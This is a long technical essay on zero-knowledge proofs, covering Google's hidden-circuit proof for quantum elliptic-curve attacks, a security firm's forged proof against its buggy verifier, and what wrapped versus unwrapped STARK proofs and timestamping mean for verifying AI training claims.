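Google's researchers had found a way to add points on secp256k1, the step that takes up most of Shor's algorithm, with far fewer quantum resources. In March 2026, Google published a wrapped SP1 proof so that people could believe its resource estimates without seeing the circuits, rather than to save gas on a blockchain. An AI developer making a claim about training is in a similar position, because outsiders care whether the claim is true and the evidence is too sensitive to publish. By early June, a security company had gotten the verifier to accept a proof of a false claim, and a French researcher had published circuits much like Google's.

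### What Google proved

An ordinary computer usually can't simulate a large quantum circuit, because describing the state of n qubits can take 2^n numbers. Google therefore proved a claim only about point addition circuits of a restricted type, which Babbush and colleagues call *kickmix*. Apart from some measurements and phase changes, a kickmix circuit performs reversible logic on bits, so an ordinary program can follow it gate by gate for any one input.

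Google's guest program is a simulator of this kind. The prover supplies the secret circuit as a private input, and the program then

- hashes the circuit with SHA-256 and outputs the hash
- derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes
- runs the circuit on each input and stops with an error if a result is wrong
- checks the circuit's size against limits that it also outputs

Google published proofs for two circuits, one designed to use few qubits and the other few gates:

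| Proven limit | Low-qubit circuit | Low-gate circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates, averaged over the tests | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million |

The circuits don't have to be right on every input. If 1% of the points in a superposition are wrong, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9024 chance, or about 2^−130, of passing all 9,024 random tests.

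Google's method uses Fiat–Shamir to derive the tests from the circuit's own bytes, so the prover can again retry in private, here by making harmless changes to the circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that used Google's test method, in which participants retried by varying a 48-bit number in the circuit file. A circuit that fails on 0.37% of inputs could be expected to pass about once in 2^48 attempts. Hiding an error rate of 1% would take about 2^130 attempts, far more work than breaking BN254 on ordinary computers.

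To get from one addition to a whole attack, Babbush and colleagues use a known method with 28 additions, each of which needs another 3 × 2^16 Toffoli gates to look up points in a table. For the low-qubit circuit, the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

which fits the paper's limit of 90 million. The guest program doesn't check this step, but anyone can, because the formula is public. The proof also doesn't cover the number of physical qubits or the running time, which depend on assumptions about hardware.

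*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) explains that, to work inside a quantum computer, a circuit must not only add correctly but also clear its temporary qubits and leave no unwanted phases. Otherwise it would spoil the interference that Shor's algorithm relies on. The contest tested for all three requirements. Google's published formal statement covers only correct addition, so a reader has to study the guest program to find out how it handles the other two.

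### Why Google hid the circuits and wrapped the proof

Google's team had published in full its earlier work on breaking RSA. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who co-wrote the paper, says there was "pushback on the wisdom of publishing" this time. He puts the chance of a large quantum computer within years at more than 10% but not more than 50%. If one came that soon, some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and publishing the details might help attackers more than defenders.

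Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, argue that publishing estimates without evidence can itself damage a cryptocurrency, because its value depends partly on public confidence. The compromise was to publish a zero-knowledge proof, and they urged other research teams to do the same. The proof did reveal that the circuits use reversible logic and handle the secret number in groups of bits, but Babbush and colleagues point out that all recent work on the problem does so.

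Google chose Groth16 for secrecy, because SP1's STARKs are not zero-knowledge. The small size of Groth16 proofs hardly mattered, since nobody had to check the proof on a blockchain. A zero-knowledge STARK would have provided the same secrecy without using BN254.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledge a "practical irony" in this choice, since a quantum attack of the kind they describe could forge the proof itself. They respond that no such machine exists yet, which is a good answer for a claim that people had to judge in 2026. Forging the proof this way would also have confirmed the paper's main warning. Publishing SP1's STARK instead would have left the same weakness, because of the STARK's memory check.

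### A false claim that passed

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof. The company's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* reports that Google's verifier accepted it as proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Such a circuit can't exist, because point addition involves multiplying values held in qubits, and the other permitted gates can't do that.

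Trail of Bits found errors in the guest program, which did not fully check the file the prover gave it. It did not break a hash function or an elliptic curve. A specially made file could make the program run Toffoli gates without counting them, and could also erase information, which a reversible circuit can't do. The file actually used almost six million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits. Making the proof took about four hours on four NVIDIA H100 graphics cards, according to Trail of Bits' *PoC for breaking Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*.

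The proof was cryptographically valid, because the guest program did run on that file and output those numbers. But the numbers were not true of any quantum circuit. Checking the three curve points therefore couldn't reveal a problem, and the proof passed under the same program key as Google's own. An expert would have been suspicious of zero Toffoli gates, but Trail of Bits could have chosen almost any figure, including two million, which would have looked like ordinary progress.

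Removing the wrapper would not have helped. The inner STARK was also a valid proof of a run that had taken place, so a verifier would have accepted it too. The same is true of a proof from any quantum-resistant system. Google's verifier can rebuild the guest program from its source code, but this would only have confirmed that the key belonged to the published program, which contained the errors.

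Succinct warns SP1's users that it proves only that a program ran correctly, and that developers must make their programs memory-safe and treat everything the prover supplies as untrusted. Google's program had some memory-safety checks switched off, presumably to save cycles, as Trail of Bits suggests. A check that runs millions of times noticeably increases proving time, so zkVM programmers have an incentive to leave out checks whose absence a dishonest prover could exploit.

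Google corrected the program and released new proofs in version 2 of the paper, submitted in mid-April. The correction changed the program's key, so a verifier using the new key will reject the false proof. Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims are unaffected.

The hashes of the two circuits also changed, because Google now hashes the circuit files directly instead of the program's internal version of them. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are identical, but outsiders can't confirm that from the hashes. Google could have proved it in zero knowledge, with a program that computes both hashes from one secret file.

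### How the circuits became public

The secret lasted two months. At the start of June, Schrottenloher (2026) published two circuits with complete code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They use about 1.5% more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. Gidney confirmed that the key ideas were the same and explained that they had got out through an earlier Google paper about an unrelated algorithm. That paper described a way to do multiplication, the part of point addition that uses the most resources, with fewer qubits. Google's team had not expected the secret to last the year.

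Other groups then improved on both sets of circuits:

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per addition |
|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit (hidden) | 1,175 | at most 2.7 million |
| Google, low-gate (hidden) | 1,425 | at most 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Trail of Bits | 1,169 | 2.09 million |
| Long and colleagues | 1,162 | 1.68 million |

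The Trail of Bits circuit in this table is a real one, from *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1*, which builds on Schrottenloher's design and tests the result with Google's simulator. The last circuit comes from the contest, where more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved on one another's work. Its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, since they include the table lookups. Long and colleagues report that it gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs, while Google's circuits passed all 9,024 of their tests.

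These results show that circuits of that size exist, which was the part of Google's claim that mattered to anyone planning a defence. They don't confirm that Google's hidden files are what Google said they were.

Gidney now thinks such proofs are the wrong way to publish research and that "we should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution draws far more people to the problem, and Google's paper led directly to the contest. Just knowing that a solution exists can make it easier to find. The announcement also tells criminals whom to threaten for the details. Trail of Bits says it found the errors only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and thorough instructions.

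### How far training claims resemble this one

Like Google, an AI developer would keep its files private, publish their hashes, and prove that a guest program had accepted them. An error in that program could let a specially made dataset or weights file pass with a false compute figure, and the developer controls every byte of those files, just as Trail of Bits controlled its circuit. Trail of Bits writes that zero-knowledge systems move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems, rather than eliminating it. People with experience in attacking software should therefore examine the guest program before an inspector or anyone else relies on its proofs. Outsiders couldn't do this if the developer kept its training code secret.

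In other respects Google's claim was much easier to support than a training claim would be. Google only had to show that a suitable circuit exists, and a file that passes an accurate test is suitable wherever it came from. A training claim is about a past event and a particular model. Even a perfect guest program can't establish that the developer deployed that model or trained no others.

Random tests also worked for Google because Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors. Such tests can easily miss rare errors. Long and colleagues found no failures in 100,000 random tests of one of their circuits, yet they could name valid inputs that break its built-in limits. Rare errors like these do little harm in a quantum attack. But if a developer used forbidden data in 0.3% of its training steps, an inspector would most want to find those steps.

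Outsiders were able to check Google's claim by solving the problem themselves. Nobody can rediscover a private dataset, so a false proof about training might go undetected until someone leaked the files. By June, little depended on Google's proof, so its weakness against future quantum computers never became a problem. If a model stays in use for ten years, people might still need to rely on a proof about it after those computers exist.

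## What the wrapper is worth when the claim is about AI training

Existing systems for proving claims about AI training handle small models, small changes to larger models, or the test results of a finished model. None runs on a zkVM, so none uses the wrapper that RISC Zero and SP1 offer, though several depend on elliptic curves anyway.

### What existing systems prove

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) showed, with a system called Kaizen, that a proof could cover the training of a neural network. Kaizen's prover trains a model by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of data, and proves that every adjustment was correct for a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10.1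 million parameters.

Later work on language models avoids most of that computation by proving only fine-tuning. In a popular method called LoRA, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a few small matrices that modify them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that such matrices came from a public starting model, a committed dataset and declared settings. Each step gets a proof of about 220 kB, which takes 17 to 31 seconds to make, and recursion merges these proofs. The proof can also enforce quotas, such as at most 5% medical examples.

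The paper's figures should be treated with some caution. It doesn't name the fine-tuned model, and it reports results for passes through the data of 10,000 steps each, though a pass through its largest training set, 200,000 examples in batches of 64, would take only about 3,100.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove that a private model is exactly what the public XGBoost algorithm produces from a committed dataset. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees and is common in fraud detection. The prover starts from the finished trees and shows that each split was the best one available, so it can handle all the trees in parallel and doesn't have to repeat the training inside the proof. The prover and verifier exchange messages throughout, so there is no final proof file.

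zkLLMPoT, the system of Liang and colleagues, covers the largest models but makes a narrower claim. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. This shows nothing about how the trainer produced the model. In return, the work doesn't grow with the length of the training. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving takes an estimated 131 seconds, a figure that adds up separate measurements of the model's operations on artificial data.

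| System | Tested on | Size of the proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | image model, 10.1 million parameters | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA on an unnamed language model | 4.1 MB | 0.18 s |
| ZKBoost | 100 decision trees | no file; 52 to 154 GB of messages | 19 to 53 minutes, live |
| zkLLMPoT | language models, up to 13 billion parameters | 17 to 20 MiB at 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | under 0.5 s |

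### Elliptic curves without a wrapper

Dropping a wrapper doesn't help a system whose commitments already use elliptic curves. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is the usual case for large models. Most provers for such models rely on *sumcheck*, a protocol that reduces a claim about a very long sum, such as an entry in a matrix product, to a claim about a single value. Sumcheck needs no elliptic curve, but the verifier then has to learn that value from a commitment to the weights, typically made with KZG or Hyrax, both of which use elliptic curves.

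zkLLMPoT uses Hyrax on the curve BLS12-381. It arranges the weights in rows and commits to each row as one curve point:

C = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + ρh

Here w₁, w₂, … are the weights, g₁, g₂, … and h are fixed public points, and ρ is a random number that hides the row. The commitment binds the trainer only as long as nobody knows how the public points are related. Suppose a quantum computer finds that g₁ = 5h. Then w₁ = 2 with ρ = 9 gives the same point as w₁ = 3 with ρ = 4, since both contribute 19h. The trainer can then change w₁ to anything and adjust ρ to match.

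One such discrete logarithm is enough to defeat the audit. The verifier sees only weighted sums of the weights, and the trainer can give any sum the value it wants by shifting w₁. zkLLMPoT requires the trainer to commit before reading the auditor's texts so that it can't prepare the model for the test. A trainer who knew the logarithm could commit, read the texts, and then prove any score it wanted. The same public points can serve many proofs, so computing one logarithm would break all of them, as it would with a Groth16 setup. The weights would stay secret, because every possible row has some ρ that fits C.

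Akgül and colleagues measured the only direct comparison. They built their system with two kinds of proof, one on elliptic curves and one a STARK:

| | Elliptic-curve version | STARK version |
|---|---|---|
| Final proof | 4.1 MB | 5.7 MB |
| Time to check | 181 ms | 169 ms |

Avoiding elliptic curves therefore added 1.6 MB and made checking slightly faster. The STARK version isn't automatically quantum-resistant, though. The dataset commitment is a Merkle tree, but the counters that enforce quotas use Pedersen commitments (the kind Hyrax applies to each row) or KZG, so a quantum attacker could still lie about how many medical examples it used.

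ZKBoost protects its values differently. For each private number x, the prover holds a tag M and the verifier holds a number K and a secret Δ, with M = K + xΔ. To replace x with x′, the prover would need the tag M + (x′ − x)Δ, which can't be computed without Δ. Solving discrete logarithms doesn't help, although the setup step that distributes these numbers requires its own assumptions. Because the verifier knows Δ and can make a valid tag for any number, nobody else has reason to trust a recording of the exchange. An inspector who used ZKBoost could not later prove to a court or another government what the developer had shown. Melissaris and colleagues leave publicly checkable proofs to future work.

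### The distance to a frontier run

A zkVM could in principle run an ordinary training program, but far too slowly. In the *vApps* measurements, SP1 proved about 1.9 million cycles per second on one graphics card. Passing 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 53 trillion additions and multiplications, two per parameter for each token. Even at one operation per cycle, SP1 would need 324 days. zkLLM, whose circuits are designed for language models, takes 13 minutes on one data-centre GPU, according to Xia and colleagues.

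That is a single pass with no learning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At SP1's rate, one card would need about 170 billion years to prove that much computation. A dedicated matrix circuit inside the zkVM would shorten the proving time, as dedicated hashing circuits already do for hashes.

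Specialised systems come much closer to making proofs of training practical, but they are still far too slow. Xia and colleagues list VeriLoRA, which takes two to four minutes to prove one LoRA step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for full training, proving a three-month run would take the developer's whole cluster 250 years.

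Arithmetic is another obstacle, because AI chips train with floating-point numbers, and the results vary slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. Akgül, Melissaris, Liang and their colleagues all prove calculations on whole numbers that stand for decimals. Akgül and colleagues found that this and other approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%. A developer would have to train with these approximations from the start, or the proof would describe a slightly different run from the one that produced the model.

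For now, zkVMs suit claims about the records around a training run. An ordinary program can check that the entries in a compute log add up to the declared total, or that a list of file fingerprints contains none from a banned list. Someone could prove the result of such a check with RISC Zero or SP1 today, and would then have to decide whether to wrap the proof.

### What a registry would have to store

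The verifier of a training claim would usually be a regulator, a treaty inspector or an auditor, who has an ordinary computer and doesn't pay gas. Cardinal Cryptography's laptop test showed that the wrapper would save such a verifier almost nothing on a single proof.

The saving could matter more to a registry that collects many proofs. The table uses RISC Zero's STARK of 217 kB and a Groth16 proof of 260 bytes:

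| What the registry holds | As STARKs | As Groth16 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One proof for one run | 217 kB | 260 bytes |
| One proof for each of 10,000 runs | 2.17 GB | 2.6 MB |
| A proof for each of a million steps in one run | 217 GB | 260 MB |
| The same million steps after recursion | 217 kB | 260 bytes |

The STARKs for ten thousand runs would fit on a phone, and a laptop could check them all in about two minutes. Only the third row looks inconvenient. Over a 100-megabit connection, an inspector would need almost five hours to download the 217 GB of STARKs, and then three and a half hours to check them. The wrapped proofs would take 21 seconds to download and an hour and a half to check.

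But avoiding that wait by wrapping takes a lot of computing. On the same laptop, wrapping took 67 seconds per proof, so wrapping a million proofs would take more than two years. Merging them by recursion instead would take about a million joins. A join should take about as long as a lift, or 12 seconds, so the joins would take roughly 140 days. The result would be one 217 kB STARK, 1,200 times smaller than the million wrapped proofs together. Real provers would use faster machines. Akgül and colleagues merged 10,000 step proofs in 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. At that rate, merging a million would take about 15 hours.

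An inspector may also want to know the model's state partway through training, and a single merged proof only connects the start of training to the end. The prover could stop merging early and keep one proof for every thousand steps. That would leave a thousand proofs totaling 217 MB, which a laptop could check in 12 seconds.

The people who build these systems don't seem to consider a few hundred kilobytes a problem. Liang and colleagues' proofs are about 80 times as large as RISC Zero's, and ZKBoost can send 154 GB to check one model. Proofs of a few hundred kilobytes are also tiny compared with the models. The weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up 26 GB at two bytes each, so even the million unmerged STARKs would take no more space than nine copies of that model.

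### Blockchains, chips and very many proofs

Small proofs do help when a blockchain has to check them. A contract that automatically pays a developer for completing a training run must check the proof itself, and on Ethereum a STARK costs at least 30 times as much gas to check as a Groth16 proof. A registry that only keeps records can store the STARK's 32-byte hash on the blockchain and let readers download the proof from elsewhere and check it against the hash. The need for blockchain registries is also hypothetical so far. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) found in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that mainstream AI has not really adopted decentralised governance or infrastructure.

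A stronger case for the wrapper is a verifier inside a chip. A security module might require a valid proof before loading a model, or an accelerator might require one before running. Such modules often have little memory, so people usually assume they need small proofs.

Tests by zkmcu on a $7 microcontroller suggest that small devices need wrappers less than one might think. The tests compared two kinds of proof for Semaphore, a protocol that lets people show they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. *Semaphore on a microcontroller* reports that the Groth16 version took 1.18 seconds to check. *PQ-Semaphore at 128-bit on a $7 microcontroller* reports about 1.07 seconds for a STARK of the same kind of statement. Checking a second STARK as well brought the total to 1.6 seconds. The second one used an unrelated hash function, so a flaw in one hash function wouldn't be enough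 to cheat. Pairings are slow on such a small processor, which cancels much of Groth16's advantage. Better code can restore some of it, as when zkmcu cut the time for another Groth16 proof from 988 to 641 milliseconds.

zkmcu rates each STARK at 128 bits of security, which looks too high. Its encoding only doubles the length of each column, so a query can add at most one bit, even under the most optimistic conjecture. With 64 queries and 17 bits of grinding, that makes 81. Reaching 100 bits would take 83 queries and, in proportion, about 1.4 seconds.

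A full zkVM proof is larger and would take longer to check. The microcontroller was about 260 times slower than a laptop at checking the two Semaphore STARKs. If the same factor applies to RISC Zero's proof, which a laptop checked in 12.4 milliseconds, the chip would need about 3 seconds. Memory is a tighter limit than time. The Semaphore STARKs were at most 173 kB each and needed 304 kB of working memory, so RISC Zero's 217 kB proof might need 380 kB. The chip has 524 kB, but chips with less memory might have to read the proof in pieces. SP1's 1.3 MB proof would take perhaps 26 seconds to check and wouldn't fit in even this chip's memory all at once.

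Slow connections favour Groth16 more clearly. zkmcu's *STARK verify on a microcontroller* gives the examples of NFC, which works by touch, and LoRa, a long-range radio system for sensors. At 5 kilobits per second, a plausible rate for LoRa, a 217 kB proof takes almost six minutes to arrive and a Groth16 proof takes less than half a second. An accelerator in a data centre has a fast enough connection to avoid this delay.

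Chips may not need to check proofs. Ansari describes a proposed design in which each of thousands of small blocks on an accelerator checks a signed licence, using about 40,000 transistors. A regulator could check the training proof on an ordinary computer and then sign the licence. The chip would only have to check the signature, whatever the size of the proof. The proposed signature scheme, ECDSA, relies on elliptic curves, as pairing-based SNARKs do, so the design would need a different signature scheme to resist quantum attacks.

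Groth16 saves the most memory when the proof verifier is built into a chip, but BN254 is a risky choice there because it would be hardest to remove. Cryptography built into a chip can be impossible to update, so replacing it may mean replacing the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features on AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. A design started now might come into general use between 2032 and 2034, but IonQ expects to have machines that can break a similar curve around 2028.

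The remaining case for the wrapper is a very large number of separate proofs. Recursion needs only the proofs and no secret data, so a registry could merge proofs from many developers. Merging can't help when every proof goes to a different person. If a company attached a proof to each of a billion chatbot answers, STARKs would add 217 TB of traffic and Groth16 proofs would add 260 GB. But those proofs would be about running the model. A user needs the proof about its training only once, and could download it with the model's name and fingerprint.

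### When the prover is the likely forger

The prover usually has the most to gain from a false training claim. A developer might want to hide that it exceeded a compute limit or used forbidden data. It also writes the training code, holds the only copies of the data, and decides when to make the proof.

Under a treaty, the prover could be a state, or a company that a state protects. Ansari distinguishes commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries, and only nation-states are likely to get a large quantum computer early and keep it secret. The governments with the largest AI programmes also have large quantum programmes, so the state under inspection might be the first able to forge the proofs.

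Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Groth16 can't meet that standard against a quantum attacker, because the attacker's forged proofs look exactly like genuine ones.

The same weakness could hurt an honest developer. A rival government could take the published fingerprint of a company's model and forge a proof that the company had trained it on a banned dataset. To clear itself, the company might have to show an inspector the weights and data that the proof system was supposed to keep secret. Requiring developers to sign their proofs with a quantum-resistant signature would prevent this false accusation, but would not stop developers from making false claims.

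A developer who wants to cheat today has much easier methods. It can train an undeclared model elsewhere, or exploit an error in the guest program as Trail of Bits did. Melissaris and colleagues mention another attack, in which the developer picks the random numbers used in training to bias the model. The proof is still valid because every step is correct. Choosing those numbers by a public method after the developer has committed to its data would prevent this. Melissaris and colleagues' own proof is for a version of XGBoost that uses no randomness.

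These alternatives make a quantum forgery unlikely to be anyone's first choice, but a forgery could still do harm. Inspectors can fix a guest program and search for undeclared data centres, but no inspection would reveal a forged Groth16 proof. Disputes can also arise long after training. If a model causes harm in 2036, a court may want to know what data went into it in 2027. Unless a wrapped proof from 2027 had a reliable timestamp, nobody could rule out that the developer had forged it shortly before the trial.

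### Whether the choice matters yet

One view is that it is too early to worry about the wrapper. Ansari rates proof of training as still needing research, although it is among the mechanisms that treaties would need most. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes current proof systems as computationally heavy and hard to deploy for routine training of large models, and proposes rerunning random parts of the training instead, which adds about 14% to the computation. If proofs of frontier training are years away, their designers will know more when they choose a final format than anyone does now. Worrying about a wrapper that no training system uses yet could distract from the thousandfold overhead of proving.

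Proving time may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU. zkLLM takes 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens, or fewer than three per second, on a model less than half that size. Attestable's figure comes from its own blog, the two systems ran on different hardware, and both prove only inference, not training. But training uses many of the same operations, so designers can probably reuse some of these speedups.

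The opposite view is that people will keep whatever format they adopt first. A treaty could name a proof system in its text, and changing it might require every party's consent. Auditors would learn to use that system, and companies would build software around it. Hardware would take longest to change. Ethereum is a precedent, since projects there still wrap their proofs over BN254 nine years after it added operations for that curve.

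An inspector can install a new verifier program in minutes. Replacing an old proof with one in a newer format is harder, because the developer must have kept the weights, the data and the training records, and must pay for the proving again.

Nobody can replace a commitment in this way, because its value comes from having fixed the data and weights before anyone asked about them. A new commitment made in 2036 would show only what the developer chose to present that year. If the original was a Pedersen or KZG commitment, a developer with a quantum computer could open it to different contents. SHA-256 fingerprints have no comparable weakness, and any later proof system could use them, although hashing large files inside a proof takes extra computation. The choice of commitment is therefore urgent even if proofs of frontier training are years away.

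The choice of proof is just as hard to reverse if the developer can't keep its records. Privacy law or a licence may require the developer to delete training data, and after that it can't make a new proof and is left with whatever proof it made before.

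## Keeping the inner proof and dating the wrapped one

A developer that will have to delete its training data can decide beforehand which proofs to make, where to store them, and how to show when they were made. Existing software is enough for all of this. The simplest option is to keep the STARK proof without wrapping it.

### Giving the verifier the STARK

RISC Zero's software returns a proof and its public outputs in a file called a *receipt*. RISC Zero's *Proof System Overview* lists three kinds: composite, with one STARK per segment; succinct, with a single STARK for the whole run; and Groth16. The programmer chooses one when calling the prover, and `ProverOpts::succinct()` selects the single STARK, according to RISC Zero's *Struct ProverOpts*. In SP1, the programmer adds `.compressed()` to the proving request, and Succinct's *SP1 Verifier* includes a module that checks the resulting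 proof.

A developer that pays someone else to do the proving may not have this choice. Boundless is a market where RISC Zero users buy proofs, and its *Proof Types* lists only delivery options that rely on Groth16. Developers with secret weights have another reason to avoid Boundless, since RISC Zero's *Options for Proof Generation* recommends using your own hardware when the inputs are private.

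ProveKit is a toolkit that makes hash-based proofs and can wrap them in Groth16 over BN254. Its *Security and trust model* similarly advises users who worry about quantum attacks to check the hash-based proof off the blockchain. It recommends the wrapper for cheap verification on Ethereum, "not as a long-term cryptographic anchor".

Some proofs have to work after quantum computers arrive, and a pairing-based wrapper would defeat their purpose. *Post-Quantum BIP-86 Recovery via zk-STARK Proof of BIP-32 Seed Knowledge* (Osuntokun, 2026) describes one for Bitcoin. A quantum computer could compute an owner's private key from the public key, but not the *seed* from which the owner's wallet derived that key by hashing, so the owner could still show ownership by proving knowledge of the seed. The unwrapped RISC Zero proof took about 55 seconds to make on a laptop and 1.8 seconds to check. Its size,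 about 1.7 MB, suggests that it was a composite receipt, which recursion would have shrunk to roughly 220 kB.

An inspector who adopts this policy has to refuse wrapped proofs altogether. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* that a verifier that accepts either format still accepts forgeries once the old cryptography is broken. The policy also has to specify a suitable zkVM, and SP1 wouldn't qualify because of the memory check in its STARKs.

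### Storing the STARK behind a wrapped proof

Some claims need a small proof for everyday use, for instance so that an Ethereum contract can check it. The prover has to make the STARK anyway, so it can publish the wrapped proof and archive the STARK. It would put both proofs in one file, along with the program's identifier and outputs, the source code of the guest program and the STARK verifier, and the verifier's parameters, and publish the file's SHA-256 hash next to the wrapped proof.

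If pairings fall, a later verifier would

1. fetch the file and compare its hash with the published one
2. check that the program identifier and outputs match the claim people relied on
3. compare the parameters, including the control root, with independent copies from the time
4. run the STARK verifier and ignore the wrapped proof.

The third step stops a developer from supplying a control root that permits their own recursion program. ProveKit similarly tells reviewers to check whether a client can choose which key a verifier uses. The file should also record the software version, because Succinct updates SP1's Groth16 and PLONK keys with every release.

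A valid STARK supports the claim by itself, so it doesn't matter that the wrapped proof doesn't reveal which STARK it came from. The hash shows that nobody has replaced the file since, which matters if the STARK later becomes weaker, for example because someone disproves the conjecture behind RISC Zero's 96 bits.

The hash is useless without the file. A developer that never had a valid STARK could publish the hash of a random file and report years later that the file was lost. Nobody could tell it apart from an honest developer that lost the file through bankruptcy or a disk failure. A registry can prevent this by collecting the file at the start and running the STARK verifier before it lists the wrapped proof. Each proof is about 217 kB, so several institutions could each keep a copy.

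Copying the STARK widely is risky if it isn't zero-knowledge, as with SP1. The archive would then have to encrypt it. In *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an internet standard for long-term archives, Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007) warn that a hash of an encrypted file doesn't always determine its contents, because someone might find a different key or algorithm that decrypts the file to something else. They also warn that the archive couldn't move to stronger encryption later without changing the hash. Hashing the unencrypted file together with some random bytes avoids both problems.

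### Showing when a proof existed

If the archive fails and only the 260-byte wrapped proof survives, that proof is still good evidence as long as it demonstrably existed before anyone could forge it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta made this argument about signatures in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992). If someone timestamped a document and its signature before the signature scheme broke, only the legitimate signer could have made that signature. They note that the same reasoning applies to other cryptographic protocols.

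A year earlier, Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, had shown how to date a file without having to trust the dating service. The user sends only the file's hash, y. The service numbers the requests and returns a certificate with the time t, the user's identity, the hash y, and linking information from the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Each L contains a hash of the one before, so the certificates form a chain. To back-date a file, the service would have to insert the file's hash among certificates that other users already hold, which would require a collision in the hash function H. To give it a future date, the service would need hashes it hasn't received yet. The only way left to cheat is to fabricate a chain so long that a suspicious checker gives up before reaching the end.

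Bayer and colleagues shortened the check with Merkle trees. A service that receives a million hashes in a day can combine them into one root and print it in a newspaper. Each user then keeps the 20 hashes that connect a file to the printed root. A forger would have to alter the newspaper copies in every library. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and has printed its hashes in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020).

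If an Ethereum contract has checked a wrapped proof, that proof already has a date, as long as the blockchain's history stays trustworthy. Ivezic expects the worst problems with proofs that people keep privately without such a record. Most proofs about AI training would be kept this way.

### Why an ordinary signed timestamp is not enough

In a more common kind of timestamp, an authority signs the file's hash and the time. If the signature uses ECDSA on a 256-bit curve, a quantum computer that can forge the wrapped proof can probably recover the authority's signing key too. An attacker could then forge a proof in 2035 and backdate its timestamp to 2027. Haber and Stornetta's certificates are also signed, but Haber and Stornetta remark that the chain fixes the time even without the signatures.

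Audit records for AI often have this weakness. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) finds that compact records of AI use in medicine and finance, which include the model version and hashes of the data, typically rely on signatures that a quantum computer could break. Bouncy Castle's *The evolution of timestamping from classical to post-quantum security* discusses moving timestamps to the newer signature schemes ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

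Someone who already has an old-style timestamp can renew it by Bayer and colleagues' method, timestamping the file and its old certificate together under a new system before the old one breaks. Haber and Stornetta had originally suggested renewing only the certificate. Haber (2006) explains in *Long-lived digital integrity using short-lived hash functions* that this was a mistake, because the certificate contains only the file's hash, and anyone who later found another file with the same hash could attach the certificate to that one.

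Surety originally used the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 in parallel. In 2005, after attacks on both, it switched to SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 and offered renewals to existing customers.

Gondrom and colleagues define a standard format for a series of renewals, the *evidence record*, with two kinds of renewal:

| What has become weak | What the archive timestamps again | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
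| the authority's signature or key | the old timestamp | only the old timestamp |
| the hash function in the Merkle tree | the files and all earlier timestamps | every file |

A later checker confirms that each timestamp was still valid when the next one was added, and that the last is valid today. Rehashing a 217 kB proof takes almost no work. Renewing the fingerprint of a training dataset requires the whole dataset, so a developer can't strengthen a SHA-256 fingerprint after deleting the data.

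### The uncertain cut-off date

Renewal has to happen before the old system breaks. *PQC Evidence Records* (Alhemeiri, 2026), which adapts the standard to quantum attacks, keeps this rule. But people may not know when the old system broke. Haber calls it an "arguably questionable assumption" that the old system was still secure at renewal, though a reasonable one for hash functions, since attacks on them usually improve step by step.

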